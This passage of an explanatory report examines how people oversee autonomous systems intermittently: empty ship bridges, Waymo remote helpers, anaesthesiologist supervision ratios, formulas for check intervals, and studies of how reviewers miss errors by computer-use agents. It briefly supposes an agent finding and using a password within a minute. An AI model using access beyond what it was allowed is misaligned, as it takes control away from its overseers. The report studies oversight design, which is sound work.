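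A ship has several automated functions, and the shortest deadline among them applies to the whole ship. If the navigation system can manage for two hours but the power supply may fail in ten minutes, the crew has ten minutes to respond. This is a good reason for B0 to require an engine room fit to run unattended.

If two ships approach head-on at 15 knots each, they close at 30 knots, or one nautical mile every two minutes. The table shows how far apart they must be when the system calls the officer, assuming the officer must begin turning when the ships are 3 nautical miles apart (an invented margin). Two of the response times in the table come from a survey of captains by Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025).

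| Crew | Longest response time | Distance between the ships when the system must call |
|---|---|---|
| Awake and busy with another task (Rødseth and colleagues) | about 1 min | 3.5 nautical miles |
| Slowest captain called in an emergency (Wróbel and colleagues) | 10 min | 8 |
| Asleep (Rødseth and colleagues) | about 20 min | 13 |
| Slowest captain called for a routine reason (Wróbel and colleagues) | 30 min | 18 |
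| Officer using the full B0 allowance (Lehtovaara and Tervo) | 60 min | 33 |

If radar first detects the other ship at 25 miles, the crew has 44 minutes before the turn. That is enough time for a sleeping crew to respond, but less than the hour in the B0 proposal. Position reports relayed by satellite could give earlier warning, but only of ships that transmit them. If radar first detects a small yacht at 5 miles and the two vessels close at 20 knots, they will meet in 15 minutes, before a sleeping crew can respond.

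The other ship may also change course. Suppose the system forecasts that it will pass 4 miles away, and so lets the crew sleep. When the ships are 6 miles apart, the other one turns towards the crew's ship. At a closing speed of 30 knots, they would meet in 12 minutes. The crew would arrive too late, even though the forecast was reasonable when the system made it. To guard against such a turn, the system would have to call the crew for every ship that came within about 13 miles, whatever its course. On an empty ocean, these calls might be rare enough for the system to be worthwhile, but near a coast the crew would hardly leave the bridge.

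### How quickly captains take over

Wróbel and colleagues asked 47 qualified captains about calls to the bridge from a junior officer. On average, the captains said they needed 2.9 minutes to get there and understand the situation in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes in a routine call. More experienced captains didn't report faster times. In the most stressful calls the captains could remember, they had an average of 8.1 minutes to avert the danger.

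These times suggest that ships can recall people fairly safely, but the captains were estimating from memory. They also came to a bridge where an officer was awake and could tell them what had happened. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 captains called the officer's handover effective, while only 18 said so of the bridge's alarms and messages. An officer returning to an empty bridge would have only the alarms and messages. A crew that needed 20 minutes to wake up and take over would also miss the average 8.1-minute deadline, though many of the calls to captains must have come from traffic or weather in which B0 would keep the officer on the bridge.

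The survey also shows how easily people overlook a recall condition. When Wróbel and colleagues asked for the usual reasons for a call, nobody mentioned fire, but several captains named it when asked about their most stressful experience. A list of recall conditions based on routine experience may leave out the rare events that matter most.

### Engines and other ships

Engineers can leave an engine room unattended because alarms can usually alert them to machinery faults. A designer can set an oil pressure alarm to sound while the pressure is still well within its safe range. A worn bearing tends to heat up gradually, and a leaking tank loses its contents at a measurable rate. If the engineer is slow to respond, the system can start a spare pump or stop the machine. Fires and burst pipes are exceptions, so an unattended engine room needs automatic fire and flood detection.

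Rødseth and colleagues point out that designers of bridge automation can model coastlines, weather and visibility, but generally can't know what the person steering another ship will do in a complex situation. Even if the automation correctly predicts the other ship's most likely course, the ship may take a different one too often for the prediction to be safe to rely on. Stopping is also less useful than in the engine room, because a large loaded ship takes miles to stop and then drifts, unable to move easily out of the way of others. Rødseth and colleagues therefore use the term "minimum risk condition", since a ship at sea may have no fully safe condition.

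The engine room's safety record doesn't show that an empty bridge would be safe either. While the duty engineer sleeps, an officer awake on the bridge hears the important engine alarms, notices if nobody answers them, and can keep the ship clear of danger while the engineer gets dressed. Under B0 at night, everyone on the ship might be asleep, including the captain, whom Lehtovaara and Tervo's chain of alarms would still call.

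### The 2026 code and the first trials

In May 2026, the IMO adopted its first safety code for autonomous and remotely operated ships. The code covers cargo ships and has applied since 1 July, but only as a recommendation, according to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew*. The IMO's safety committee was due to begin planning in December for a trial period for the code. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that a binding version should follow by July 2030 and come into force in January 2032.

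The code's text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), includes much of what Rødseth and colleagues proposed. A ship should have a defined operating envelope and enter a planned fallback state if it leaves that envelope. Systems critical to the autonomous operation should raise an alert when they are about to exceed their limits. The crew should then have "ample time" and enough information to understand the situation and take over. But the chapters on operation, staffing and navigation don't specify how many minutes that is. The ship's operator must propose a figure, and the government of the country where the ship is registered must accept it.

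The code requires the captain to be on board if anyone else is, though not necessarily on the bridge. Someone must keep "an appropriate and effective watch", which remote operators may do from shore. The bridge can therefore be empty while someone elsewhere watches the ship, but it is less clear whether it can be empty when nobody is watching. Autonomous ships still have to follow the collision regulations, and a government would have to decide whether cameras and microphones count as a lookout. Under the code, people responsible for the ship should also "always be able and prepared to take over". An officer in the mess room might meet that standard, but a sleeping officer probably would not.

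Several projects are trying to show that the idea can work. In Germany, the B ZERO project aimed to leave the bridge unattended for up to eight hours, according to Fraunhofer CML, a maritime research centre that took part. Fraunhofer CML (2023) describes a system that calls the officer to help if a situation becomes unclear. In June 2026, ABS (2026), an American organisation that certifies ships, announced a study with Polaris Shipping, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai and its navigation company Avikus. They will design an unattended bridge for ocean passages on a 325,000-tonne ore carrier, and Polaris will supply data on how quickly its crews respond. The data could replace estimates such as the one-hour figure in the ABB paper. The agreement covers study and design work, and doesn't permit any ship to sail with an empty bridge.

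Schipper and Hijdra (2025) reached a more cautious conclusion about inland ships that an operator steers from shore. Their Dutch study, *Exploration of safety risks in remote controlled sailing*, found that a ship needs a reliable way to hold a safe position or course by itself if the data connection fails completely, and that a competent person must stay in the wheelhouse until the ship has one. Rivers leave much less room for error than the open ocean, but the reasoning applies to both.

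### Agents that resemble engine rooms

Some agent work is much like running an engine room. When an agent converts old documents in a separate folder, software can check its spending, error rate and remaining disk space against set limits. Its faults usually develop slowly enough to catch, and it can stop without hurting anything. An agent that negotiates with suppliers by email is closer to a ship in traffic, because the person writing the next message may have changed their mind, misunderstood something or decided to deceive it. The first agent is a much better candidate for an absence phase, even if both have made equally few mistakes so far.

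Forecasting can help with steps an agent has planned. If the agent plans to change a live database at about 4 a.m. and the developer needs half an hour to wake up and read the record, the software should call by 3:30 or postpone the change until morning. Forecasting can't do much about a step the agent decides on seconds before taking it. A ship's crew has most of an hour's warning of another ship 25 miles away, but an agent can find a password and use it within a minute. For unplanned steps, the software has to block the action first and call the developer afterwards.

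The rule about the shortest deadline also applies to an agent with several jobs. Suppose it rewrites old code all night and also restarts a shop's payment service whenever the service fails. The code can wait until morning, but if the shop can tolerate only five minutes without payments, the developer can't be more than five minutes away. It would be safer to give the payment service to someone who is awake and let the agent continue with the code.

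## Robotaxi helpers who look only when called

The person who helps a robotaxi may be thousands of miles away and busy with another car, whereas a ship with an empty bridge still has its crew on board. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Alphabet's Waymo had 4,000 of these driverless taxis in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. When a car meets a situation its software can't resolve, it can send a question to a human helper, who answers and moves on to the next request. The industry calls this *remote assistance*. Waymo's helpers don't follow any car between questions, so the absence phase is the normal state and each question is a short recall.

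### How a car asks for help

Waymo explained the arrangement in a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating seven self-driving companies. The car does all the driving, including any braking or swerving to avoid a collision. When its software finds a scene ambiguous, it sends a request, which the system assigns to an available helper with the right certification. Some requests are only to check whether the car is empty or clean. Others are for a path around an obstacle. The helper looks at what the car's cameras show, sends a reply that the car can reject, and goes back to the pool.

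The software that judges whether the drive is low risk also decides when to call a person. If it is confidently wrong, nothing triggers a call, and no helper is watching who might notice the error.

Waymo says a helper answers in "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time needed to look. A driver inside a car takes about as long to take back the controls. The letter gives no worst-case time, although the senator had asked for one. The car usually settles the question itself before the helper replies.

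About 70 helpers were on duty worldwide at any time in February, roughly half in the United States and half in the Philippines. The fleet then had just over 3,000 cars, or about 43 per helper, though some cars are always parked or charging. With 20,000 cars and the same staff, there would be 286 cars per helper. Waymo expects to need fewer helpers per car as its software improves, and says that requests per mile have already fallen. It withheld the request rate and its own ratio of helpers to cars as confidential business information. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies refused to disclose how often helpers step in. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether 70 helpers are enough.

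By Waymo's count, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries over their first 127 million miles than human drivers in the same areas. This is fairly strong evidence that the cars can manage from moment to moment with nobody watching. It is much weaker evidence about the helpers, because they play no part in avoiding collisions. The figure also leaves out other harms, such as a car stopping in front of an ambulance.

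### A wrong answer about a school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with no passengers approached a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out, so traffic in both directions had to stop. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car stopped before any other vehicle did. It then sent a helper the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The helper, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the arms were still out, but there was no crash.

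The car was behaving correctly until the helper gave it false information. Investigators have not yet determined why the helper got it wrong. Markey's office asks whether the helper had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection delivered old images. A slow connection is unlikely to be the cause, because Waymo gives a typical delay of 0.15 seconds for its American centres, and the car stood still long enough for four other vehicles to pass the bus.

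A quick look without context could explain the mistake, though nobody has confirmed this. A flashing light is dark part of the time, and cars driving past a bus suggest that it isn't loading. Someone watching since the car turned into the street would have seen the bus pull up, the lights start and the arms swing out, but the helper joined partway through. Waymo also measures its helpers on handling time as well as correctness, which gives them a reason to answer quickly.

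A wrong "yes" would have kept an empty car waiting for perhaps a minute, while a wrong "no" could have killed a child. For a question like this, the system could require a second helper to agree before the car moves, or replay the last half-minute before it accepts a "no". Either step would slow the answer, but the delay would have been acceptable here.

All the companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office thinks the Austin case casts doubt on that, and the case does show a limit to this safeguard. A car can reject a suggested path if its own sensors detect a cyclist there. But when a car requests help with a bus, it does so because its software hasn't determined what the bus is doing, so it has little basis for rejecting the helper's answer.

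This was one of many such violations. Austin's school district documented 19, and Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 to correct the behaviour. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents known to the federal car safety regulator happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. In November 2026 the regulator began to examine whether the correction had worked. We can't tell from the January case how many of the other violations involved a helper, or how often helpers give wrong answers. But better driving software may not be enough, because a car that stops correctly can still get bad advice from a helper.

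### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes sends a helper a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits for the answer.

Waymo (2026) described the outage to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The first lights failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable difficulty for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for help rose far above normal. Helpers took longer to reply, and some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and restored most of it the next day.

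Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Many cars must have stopped more than once, but several reports counted each stop as a separate stalled car and gave a total of more than 1,500. Waymo adds that not every stop involved a dark signal, since ordinary traffic can also hold a car for two minutes. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

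City officials describe a much worse evening. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency crews, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires, one of them at the substation. People had to retrieve cars in person at least 63 times. The Voice of San Francisco reports that city staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and that one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* quotes a text the mayor sent Waymo at 5:46 p.m. about a car blocking a fire engine. He sent four more over the next three hours.

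The two accounts are compatible. Most crossings and stops ended well, which is what Waymo counts, but three badly placed cars out of 829 were enough to hold up an ambulance and two fire crews, and the city counts that damage. Waymo declined to say at a city hearing in March 2026 how long the cars blocked traffic, so that figure is missing. A stopped car is a safe holding state for its passengers, but at a junction it can endanger others by blocking an ambulance.

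Waymo told the hearing that the surge also slowed the hotline. People who could see the blocked streets couldn't quickly reach Waymo while its cars were also waiting for a helper.

The lights had been out for about five hours when the requests surged, so a rule reducing the number of cars in a blacked-out area could have taken effect well before the queue formed. Waymo said it kept going so that passengers could finish their trips, and the power company's estimates of when the lights would return proved too optimistic. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure".

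### What Waymo changed

An alert now warns Waymo's staff when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase. The company can also mark a whole region as blacked out. Cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", its director of product management said, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

That should prevent the same queue, but it also removes a human check during the conditions that prompted it. Removing the check is reasonable if the cars are nearly always right without it. The 7,000 crossings suggest they are, but Waymo hasn't said how many of those crossings a helper confirmed first.

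A message about dark signals addresses only one cause of stuck cars. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). Crowds and heavy traffic caused that jam, so such a message would not have helped. The mayor has asked the state to make companies prove, before deployment, that their cars can handle such events.

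KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes a new state rule, due to take effect by 1 July 2026, that requires emergency workers to be able to reach a human at the company within 30 seconds. The rule covers the hotline but does not limit how long a car may wait for a helper.

Zoox told the senator that it tracks how busy its helpers are and offers fewer robotaxis when they are stretched. This rule works as an entry condition based on the overseer's workload, which few of the other schemes described so far include. Aurora requires its driverless trucks to stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by leaving the motorway and stopping, as Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*.

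### How many machines one person can serve

Robotics researchers have a simple formula for this. *Neglect time*, *NT*, is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. *Interaction time*, *IT*, is how long a person must then spend on it. One full cycle lasts *NT* + *IT* and uses up *IT* of the person's time, so the number of machines they can serve is

*N* = (*NT* + *IT*)/*IT* = *NT*/*IT* + 1

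If a machine runs alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help, one person can serve 10/2 + 1 = 6 machines. While the person helps one, the other five are working.

This assumes that the person can start helping at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that machines spend waiting, *WT*:

*N* = *NT*/(*IT* + *WT*) + 1

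With 2 minutes of waiting, the answer falls to 10/(2 + 2) + 1 = 3.5, or three machines in practice. Waiting time includes the time a machine spends in a queue, the time the person takes to switch between machines, and the time lost because the person no longer knows what is going on. In simulations with drones, these delays cut the predicted number by up to 67%, and lost situation awareness was the largest cause. It cut the number by 36% even when operators only had to step in for exceptions.

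The extra term suits context recovery better than queueing. A person reading up on one machine can't help another, so that time uses up their capacity. A machine waiting in a queue also loses time, but the person is doing useful work elsewhere.

The formula also shows how a more careful look would affect Waymo's staffing. Suppose each helper serves 43 cars and spends 10 seconds on a request (the 10 seconds is an invented figure). The helper could just keep up if each car sent a request about once every 7 minutes. If the helper first watched what had led up to the request and took 30 seconds, each car could send one only every 21 or 22 minutes. Waymo would need either three times as many helpers or cars that request help a third as often.

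### When the requests arrive together

*NT* and *IT* are averages, and the formula works only if the machines need help one at a time. If all six machines in the first example stop at once, the last one waits 10 minutes for help, even though the person is fast enough on average.

Larger teams cope well when a few requests happen to arrive at once. If a company has 10 helpers who each need half a minute per request, together they can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day, 10 requests a minute come in at random, and fewer than one car in 25 has to wait. But if the lights fail across a district, the cars might send 30 requests a minute for 10 minutes, which is more than the helpers can answer.

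| Minutes since the lights failed | Cars waiting | Wait for a car that asks now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none |
| 5 | 50 | 2.5 min |
| 10 | 100 | 5 min |
| 15 | 50 | 2.5 min |
| 20 | 0 | none |

The surge adds 200 requests to a daily total of 14,400, an increase of 1.4%. A manager who planned staffing from daily averages would hardly notice it, even though 100 cars are stopped in the road at its peak.

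The December figures fit this pattern. Seven thousand crossings spread evenly over 11 hours come to about 11 a minute. Seventy helpers who took half a minute per request could answer 140 a minute, so the average load doesn't explain the backlog, even if every crossing produced a request. The requests may have come in bursts, the answers may have taken much longer than half a minute, or only some of the helpers may have been certified to handle them. Waymo has not published the data needed to tell which explanation is right.

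A real queue can also make itself longer, because a stopped car creates problems for the cars behind it. The head of San Francisco's firefighters' union told KQED that if the first car in a line doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights". The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith also pointed out, on the website of Stanford CIS, a research centre for internet law, that some robotaxis in the city were blocking other robotaxis. Staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if each helper deals with one car separately.

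### One anaesthesiologist, several operating rooms

Hospitals have run a similar scheme for decades, and they record how patients fare. In many American hospitals, one anaesthesiologist covers up to four operating rooms at once, while a nurse anaesthetist or a trainee stays with each patient throughout. The anaesthesiologist attends the critical moments, such as putting the patient to sleep, and comes when a colleague calls.

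*Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (Burns and colleagues, 2022) compared 578,815 operations at 23 hospitals. It matched similar patients and operations, then counted the patients who died within 30 days or had a major complication, such as heart or breathing trouble, bleeding or infection.

| Rooms the anaesthesiologist covered, on average | Patients who died or had a major complication |
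|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 5.06% |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 5.25% |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 5.75% |

Between the first row and the last, the risk rises by about 14%, or 7 more patients in every 1,000. That difference is small for each patient but large across a country with millions of operations a year. Burns and colleagues did not assign the doctors at random. A hospital may have each anaesthesiologist cover more operations at once on days when nurses and surgeons are also overstretched, and matching patients can't fully correct for that. The study also doesn't show that the extra harm came from critical moments the doctor missed.

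Such moments often coincide. In *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts and Critical Portions of Anesthetics*, Epstein and Dexter (2012) used a year of records from one hospital to work out when patients needed an anaesthesiologist in the room and how often there would have been too few available. With each anaesthesiologist covering two rooms, there would have been a shortage at least once on 35% of days, rising to 99% with three rooms.

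Most of these lapses happened before 8 a.m. because the hospital started its first operations of the day at the same time. Preparing each first patient took about 22 minutes on average, so a doctor who stayed for the whole preparation in three rooms, one after another, would reach the third patient 44 minutes late. Epstein and Dexter suggest staggering the first operations or bringing in more anaesthesiologists for the early morning. Both remedies work because the rush comes at a known time, which a power cut rarely does.

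When supervision lapsed in this study, a trained person was still in the room with the patient and could begin to deal with an emergency before the doctor arrived, whereas a robotaxi has only its software. The hospital figures may therefore understate the risk when one person oversees several systems that have nobody beside them. But most questions from robotaxis matter far less than a patient's breathing, and a car can usually stop.

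### Several agents and one developer

The same arithmetic applies to a developer who runs several coding agents. If each agent works for 30 minutes between questions and each question takes 5 minutes to answer, the formula gives a limit of seven agents. If the developer also needs 10 minutes per question to read what the agent has been doing, the limit drops to three. The developer could still run seven by skipping the reading, but would then answer much as the helper in Michigan did.

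Agents are also likely to stop at about the same time. They often share a model, a password and outside services, so one expired password can halt all seven within minutes. If the developer spends 15 minutes on each, the last would wait an hour and a half. The delay only wastes time if the agent has stopped somewhere harmless, but an agent that has locked a customer table needs help sooner. The software should therefore order the queue by how much harm waiting would do, and show the developer when several agents have stopped for the same reason.

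One answer could then release all the agents, as Waymo's message about a blackout does for its cars. But a wrong answer would also reach all of them. The helper's "No" in Austin sent one car past a bus, and the same answer given to a fleet could have sent many cars past buses. A developer can limit this risk by giving the answer to one agent first and checking what it does before releasing the rest.

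If agents submit a plan for approval soon after they start, the developer can start them 15 minutes apart, as a hospital might stagger its first operations. No schedule will prevent a failure that affects several agents at once, so the number left running overnight should depend on how long the last one in the queue could safely wait for help.

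## Checking a computer-use agent at intervals

A robotaxi helper looks only when the car asks for help, but an overseer can also return on a schedule, say after every ten or twenty steps. A scheduled check can catch a mistake the agent makes confidently, which would never lead it to call the overseer back. Checks also take time when nothing is wrong, so the overseer has to decide how far apart they should be. Researchers have studied this with *computer-use agents*, which operate ordinary programs and websites by reading the screen, clicking and typing.

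### How people look for an agent's mistake

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) began by watching eight people use three existing agents to plan a trip, fill a shopping cart, turn scanned invoices into a spreadsheet, edit an image and play a cooking game. Participants checked every step of the first task but only the final result of the other four.

When people saw that the final screen didn't match what they wanted, most read from the beginning until they found the first bad step. Then they told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid everything from there. Zhou and colleagues call this pattern confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo.

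The most common error was a mismatch between the agent's list of actions and what it had done. In the trip task, the list recorded a click on 4 July but the screenshot showed 9 July selected, so anyone who read only the list would have missed the error.

The pattern had exceptions. One participant who knew the cooking game well skipped the early steps and went straight to the likely problem. People also preferred to fix small mistakes themselves. Some choices had no clear right answer, such as a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport.

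Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. Checking every step was also unpopular, and one participant said of it, "I'd rather do it myself".

### Checks placed by a model

Zhou and colleagues then built a model that places checks to minimise the expected time for the whole task. For each possible stretch between checks, it counts the time the user needs to confirm the result. If the result is wrong, it adds the time to read forward from the last checked step to the first error and the time for the agent to redo the work from there.

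The model weights these costs by the probability that the first error occurs at each step. If every step succeeds with probability *p*, the first error comes at step *m* with probability *p*^(*m*−1) × (1 − *p*). Zhou and colleagues assumed that a shopping agent gets each step right 87.5% of the time, so it would complete eight steps without an error about 34% of the time. The calculation runs backwards from the last step, so when it evaluates an earlier check, the best plan for the steps after that check is already known.

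In a test of the model, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that ran at a fixed speed and made errors taken from real agents. They did pairs of similar tasks, one with checks where the model placed them and the other with a single check at the end. The error occurred at the same point in both tasks. Tasks of 8 to 16 steps took an average of 229 seconds with the model's checks and 265 seconds with the single check, a reduction of 13.5%. Intermediate checks were preferred by 39 participants, while 7 preferred the single check and 2 had no preference.

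| Position of the error | Total time with intermediate checks |
|---|---|
| Early in the task | about 29% less |
| Middle | about 2% less |
| Late | 4.5% more |

The saving came almost entirely from early errors, because a late error leaves little to redo. Checks were also 38% quicker on average, since people had to think about only the most recent steps.

This is good evidence for spacing out checks when the user stays nearby, but weaker evidence about longer absences. The tasks took about four minutes, too short for participants to forget what they had asked for. Six of the seven trials contained an error, which gave participants good reason to look for one. The model also assumes that a person who checks always notices an error, but studies of people reviewing real agents' work have found much lower detection rates.

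### The simplest schedule

A simpler model gives a formula for the interval. Suppose the overseer checks every *T* steps and each check takes *c* minutes. Checking then costs *c*/*T* minutes per step. Errors arise at a rate of *e* per step, and the agent has to redo everything from the error onwards, at a cost of *r* minutes per step. An error is equally likely anywhere in the interval, so on average about *T*/2 steps need redoing. The total loss per step is

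*L* = *c*/*T* + *e* × *r* × *T*/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The loss is smallest where its slope is zero, which means −*c*/*T*² + *e* × *r*/2 = 0, and therefore

*T* = √(2*c*/(*e* × *r*))

If a check takes 2 minutes, 2% of steps go wrong and each redone step takes a minute, the best interval between checks is √200, or about 14 steps.

| Steps between checks | Checking, minutes per step | Redoing, minutes per step | Total |
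|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.01 | 2.01 |
| 7 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 28 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.02 |

Halving or doubling the best interval raises the loss by only a quarter, so a rough estimate of the error rate is good enough. Because of the square root, if errors became a hundred times rarer, the best interval would be only ten times longer. The formula is less accurate for long intervals because it counts two errors in the same interval separately. With 14 steps, two errors fall in the same interval only about 3% of the time.

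The question of how often to check predates AI agents. In 1970 the engineer Thomas Sheridan published a procedure for calculating how long a process's supervisor should wait between readings, assuming the supervisor readjusts the controls after each one. *Supervisory sampling and control* describes an experiment in which people chose when to sample a randomly varying signal that they had to predict. They were penalized for each sample and for inaccurate predictions. Participants consistently departed from the best strategy, so people don't seem to find the best schedule by instinct, which is a reason to let software suggest when to check.

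### What breaks the formula

The formula assumes that the agent can fix any error by redoing work. But if the agent emails confidential prices to the wrong customer at step 3, checking at step 4 instead of step 14 doesn't undo the mistake, so the overseer has to check before the email goes out. Zhou and colleagues likewise recommend mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

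Checks also miss errors. Suppose each check has a probability *d* of catching an error that is present. On average, an error then survives (1 − *d*)/*d* further checks, each *T* steps apart, and the best interval becomes

*T* = √(*c*/(*e* × *r* × (1/*d* − 1/2)))

With *d* = 1, this is the original formula. If *d* is 0.39, the share of hidden defects that programmers fixed in one recent study, the best interval falls from 14 steps to 7, and even at that interval the loss doubles to 0.57 minutes per step. This assumes that each check is independent of the earlier ones. But a reviewer who overlooks a fault because the tests pass will probably overlook it again at the next check. In that case, a different kind of check would help more than a shorter interval.

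Longer absences also leave more to review. If each step adds a fixed amount of review time, the best interval doesn't change, because the overseer has to read every step at some point anyway. But review time may grow faster than that when the overseer has to compare each action with all the earlier ones it might depend on. Suppose reviewing *T* steps takes 2 + 0.03 × *T*² minutes (an invented figure). Reviewing 7 steps then takes about 3.5 minutes, but reviewing 100 takes five hours, three times as long as the agent would spend on them at a minute a step. The best interval is again about 7 steps. The shorter checks in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues show that review time grows with the amount of work, but not how fast. In practice, people may skim a long record and miss errors instead of spending the extra hours.

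Agents notice and repair some errors before the next check. *When to Intervene?* (2026) provides data on this from 1,259 runs by agents that browsed websites, edited documents or worked across several programs. It marks where 1,403 errors began, whether the agent visibly recognised them and whether it recovered. If agents repaired half of their errors without any loss before anyone checked, the best interval in the example would rise from 14 steps to 20. But Yan, Roze and colleagues found that errors tend to follow earlier errors, so an overseer who finds one should make the next check sooner.

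The figure of 2 minutes per check also applies only if the overseer still remembers the task. If they have to recover context first and each check takes 20 minutes, the best interval rises to about 45 steps and the loss triples to roughly 0.9 minutes per step. Faster context recovery therefore saves time at every check and makes more frequent checks worthwhile.

### Replays and lists of changes

*Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006) divides recovery from an interruption into four stages. People prepare before they leave, remember on their return what they were doing, find out what has changed, and work out what the changes mean. Designers have paid little attention to the third stage, perhaps because they expect people to notice changes.

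*Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005) describes an earlier experiment in which 35 people watched a simulated airspace with about 50 aircraft and had to report significant changes, such as an aircraft coming closer or suddenly losing altitude. The screen went blank five times in each 15-minute session, for either 30 seconds or 2 minutes, while the aircraft kept moving. Some participants could replay the missed period at 20 times normal speed. Others had a table that listed each change and highlighted the aircraft on the map when they selected it.

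| Aid on return | Time to report each change made during the interruption | Changes missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 s | up to 48% |
| Replay | 32 s | about half |
| List of changes | 10 s | none |

People were slower with replay than with no aid, because watching it took time, the live situation kept changing meanwhile, and they still had to spot the changes themselves. Yet they used it about 30 times a session throughout the experiment. Another group saw markers on the aircraft that had changed, but the markers didn't show what the change was. This group missed few changes but made the most mistakes about what had happened, because they often had to guess.

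People without an aid also missed 30% of changes while they were watching. They might therefore have missed much of what they missed after an interruption even if they had not been interrupted. A list of changes could help an overseer who never leaves, as well as one who has just come back.

The list had a large advantage in this test because participants only had to report changes, and the software had already found every one. An agent's software can list every file the agent altered, but it can't reliably identify which alterations were mistakes.

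A list can also hinder people when they have more to do. In *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment* (Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues, 2015), 62 students defended a simulated ship by classifying aircraft, judging how soon hostile ones would arrive and firing missiles at them. After a 24-second interruption, students without an aid took 2.1 seconds to make their first move, those with a table of changes took 2.6, and those with a timeline of approaching aircraft took 3.0. Students with the table also reported a higher mental load, and those with the timeline defended the ship less well.

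These results contradict the earlier ones less than they seem to. Hodgetts and colleagues made sure that no aircraft turned hostile during or just after the interruption, so the table contained little important news. The students barely looked at either aid, but each still took up part of a busy screen. A list of changes is therefore most likely to help when a lot has happened and the overseer has time to read it, for instance because the agent has paused.

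The quick first moves are also a poor measure of recovery. The students made decisions more slowly after an interruption, and Hodgetts and colleagues found that the effects could last up to a minute. Drivers similarly touch the controls well before they regain stable control. Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues (2014) report in *Situation Awareness Recovery* that people recovering from an interruption glance at more objects, for less time each, and often return to things they had looked at before it. An overseer might therefore recover faster if the screen showed what they were examining when they left, with a note of what they meant to check next.

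None of these interruptions lasted more than two minutes, so the recovery times are probably much too short for an overnight run.

### Finding errors in an agent's work

An overseer who returns to an agent usually finds a long record of its actions, a summary, or both. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people approving an agent's steps must keep its goals, current state and earlier actions in mind, and that current interfaces were not designed to help them do this. Recent experiments suggest that better summaries help somewhat, but that people still miss many errors.

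*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and records its plan, actions and screenshots. In one study, participants ran several tasks at once, including working out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. People and agent together got that task wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

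In the next study, participants imagined returning to finished work and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. They saw one of three summaries and could also consult the full record. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The cited text explained the answer and linked its claims to screenshots. The specification listed what the task required, ticked off what the agent had done, and stated the agent's assumptions.

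| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 7.1 min |
| Cited text | 52% | 4.9 min |
| Specification | 65% | 9.0 min |

The ranking is uncertain because each summary came with different questions and only two wrong answers. The review times are even less reliable, since the cited text was the quickest to review when the answer was wrong and the slowest when it was right.

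People said they often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable, but an agent can have a sensible plan and still carry out a step incorrectly. The flowchart drew the most attention to the process. The list of assumptions helped because it showed choices people might not have thought to question, such as assuming that the family would bring no guests.

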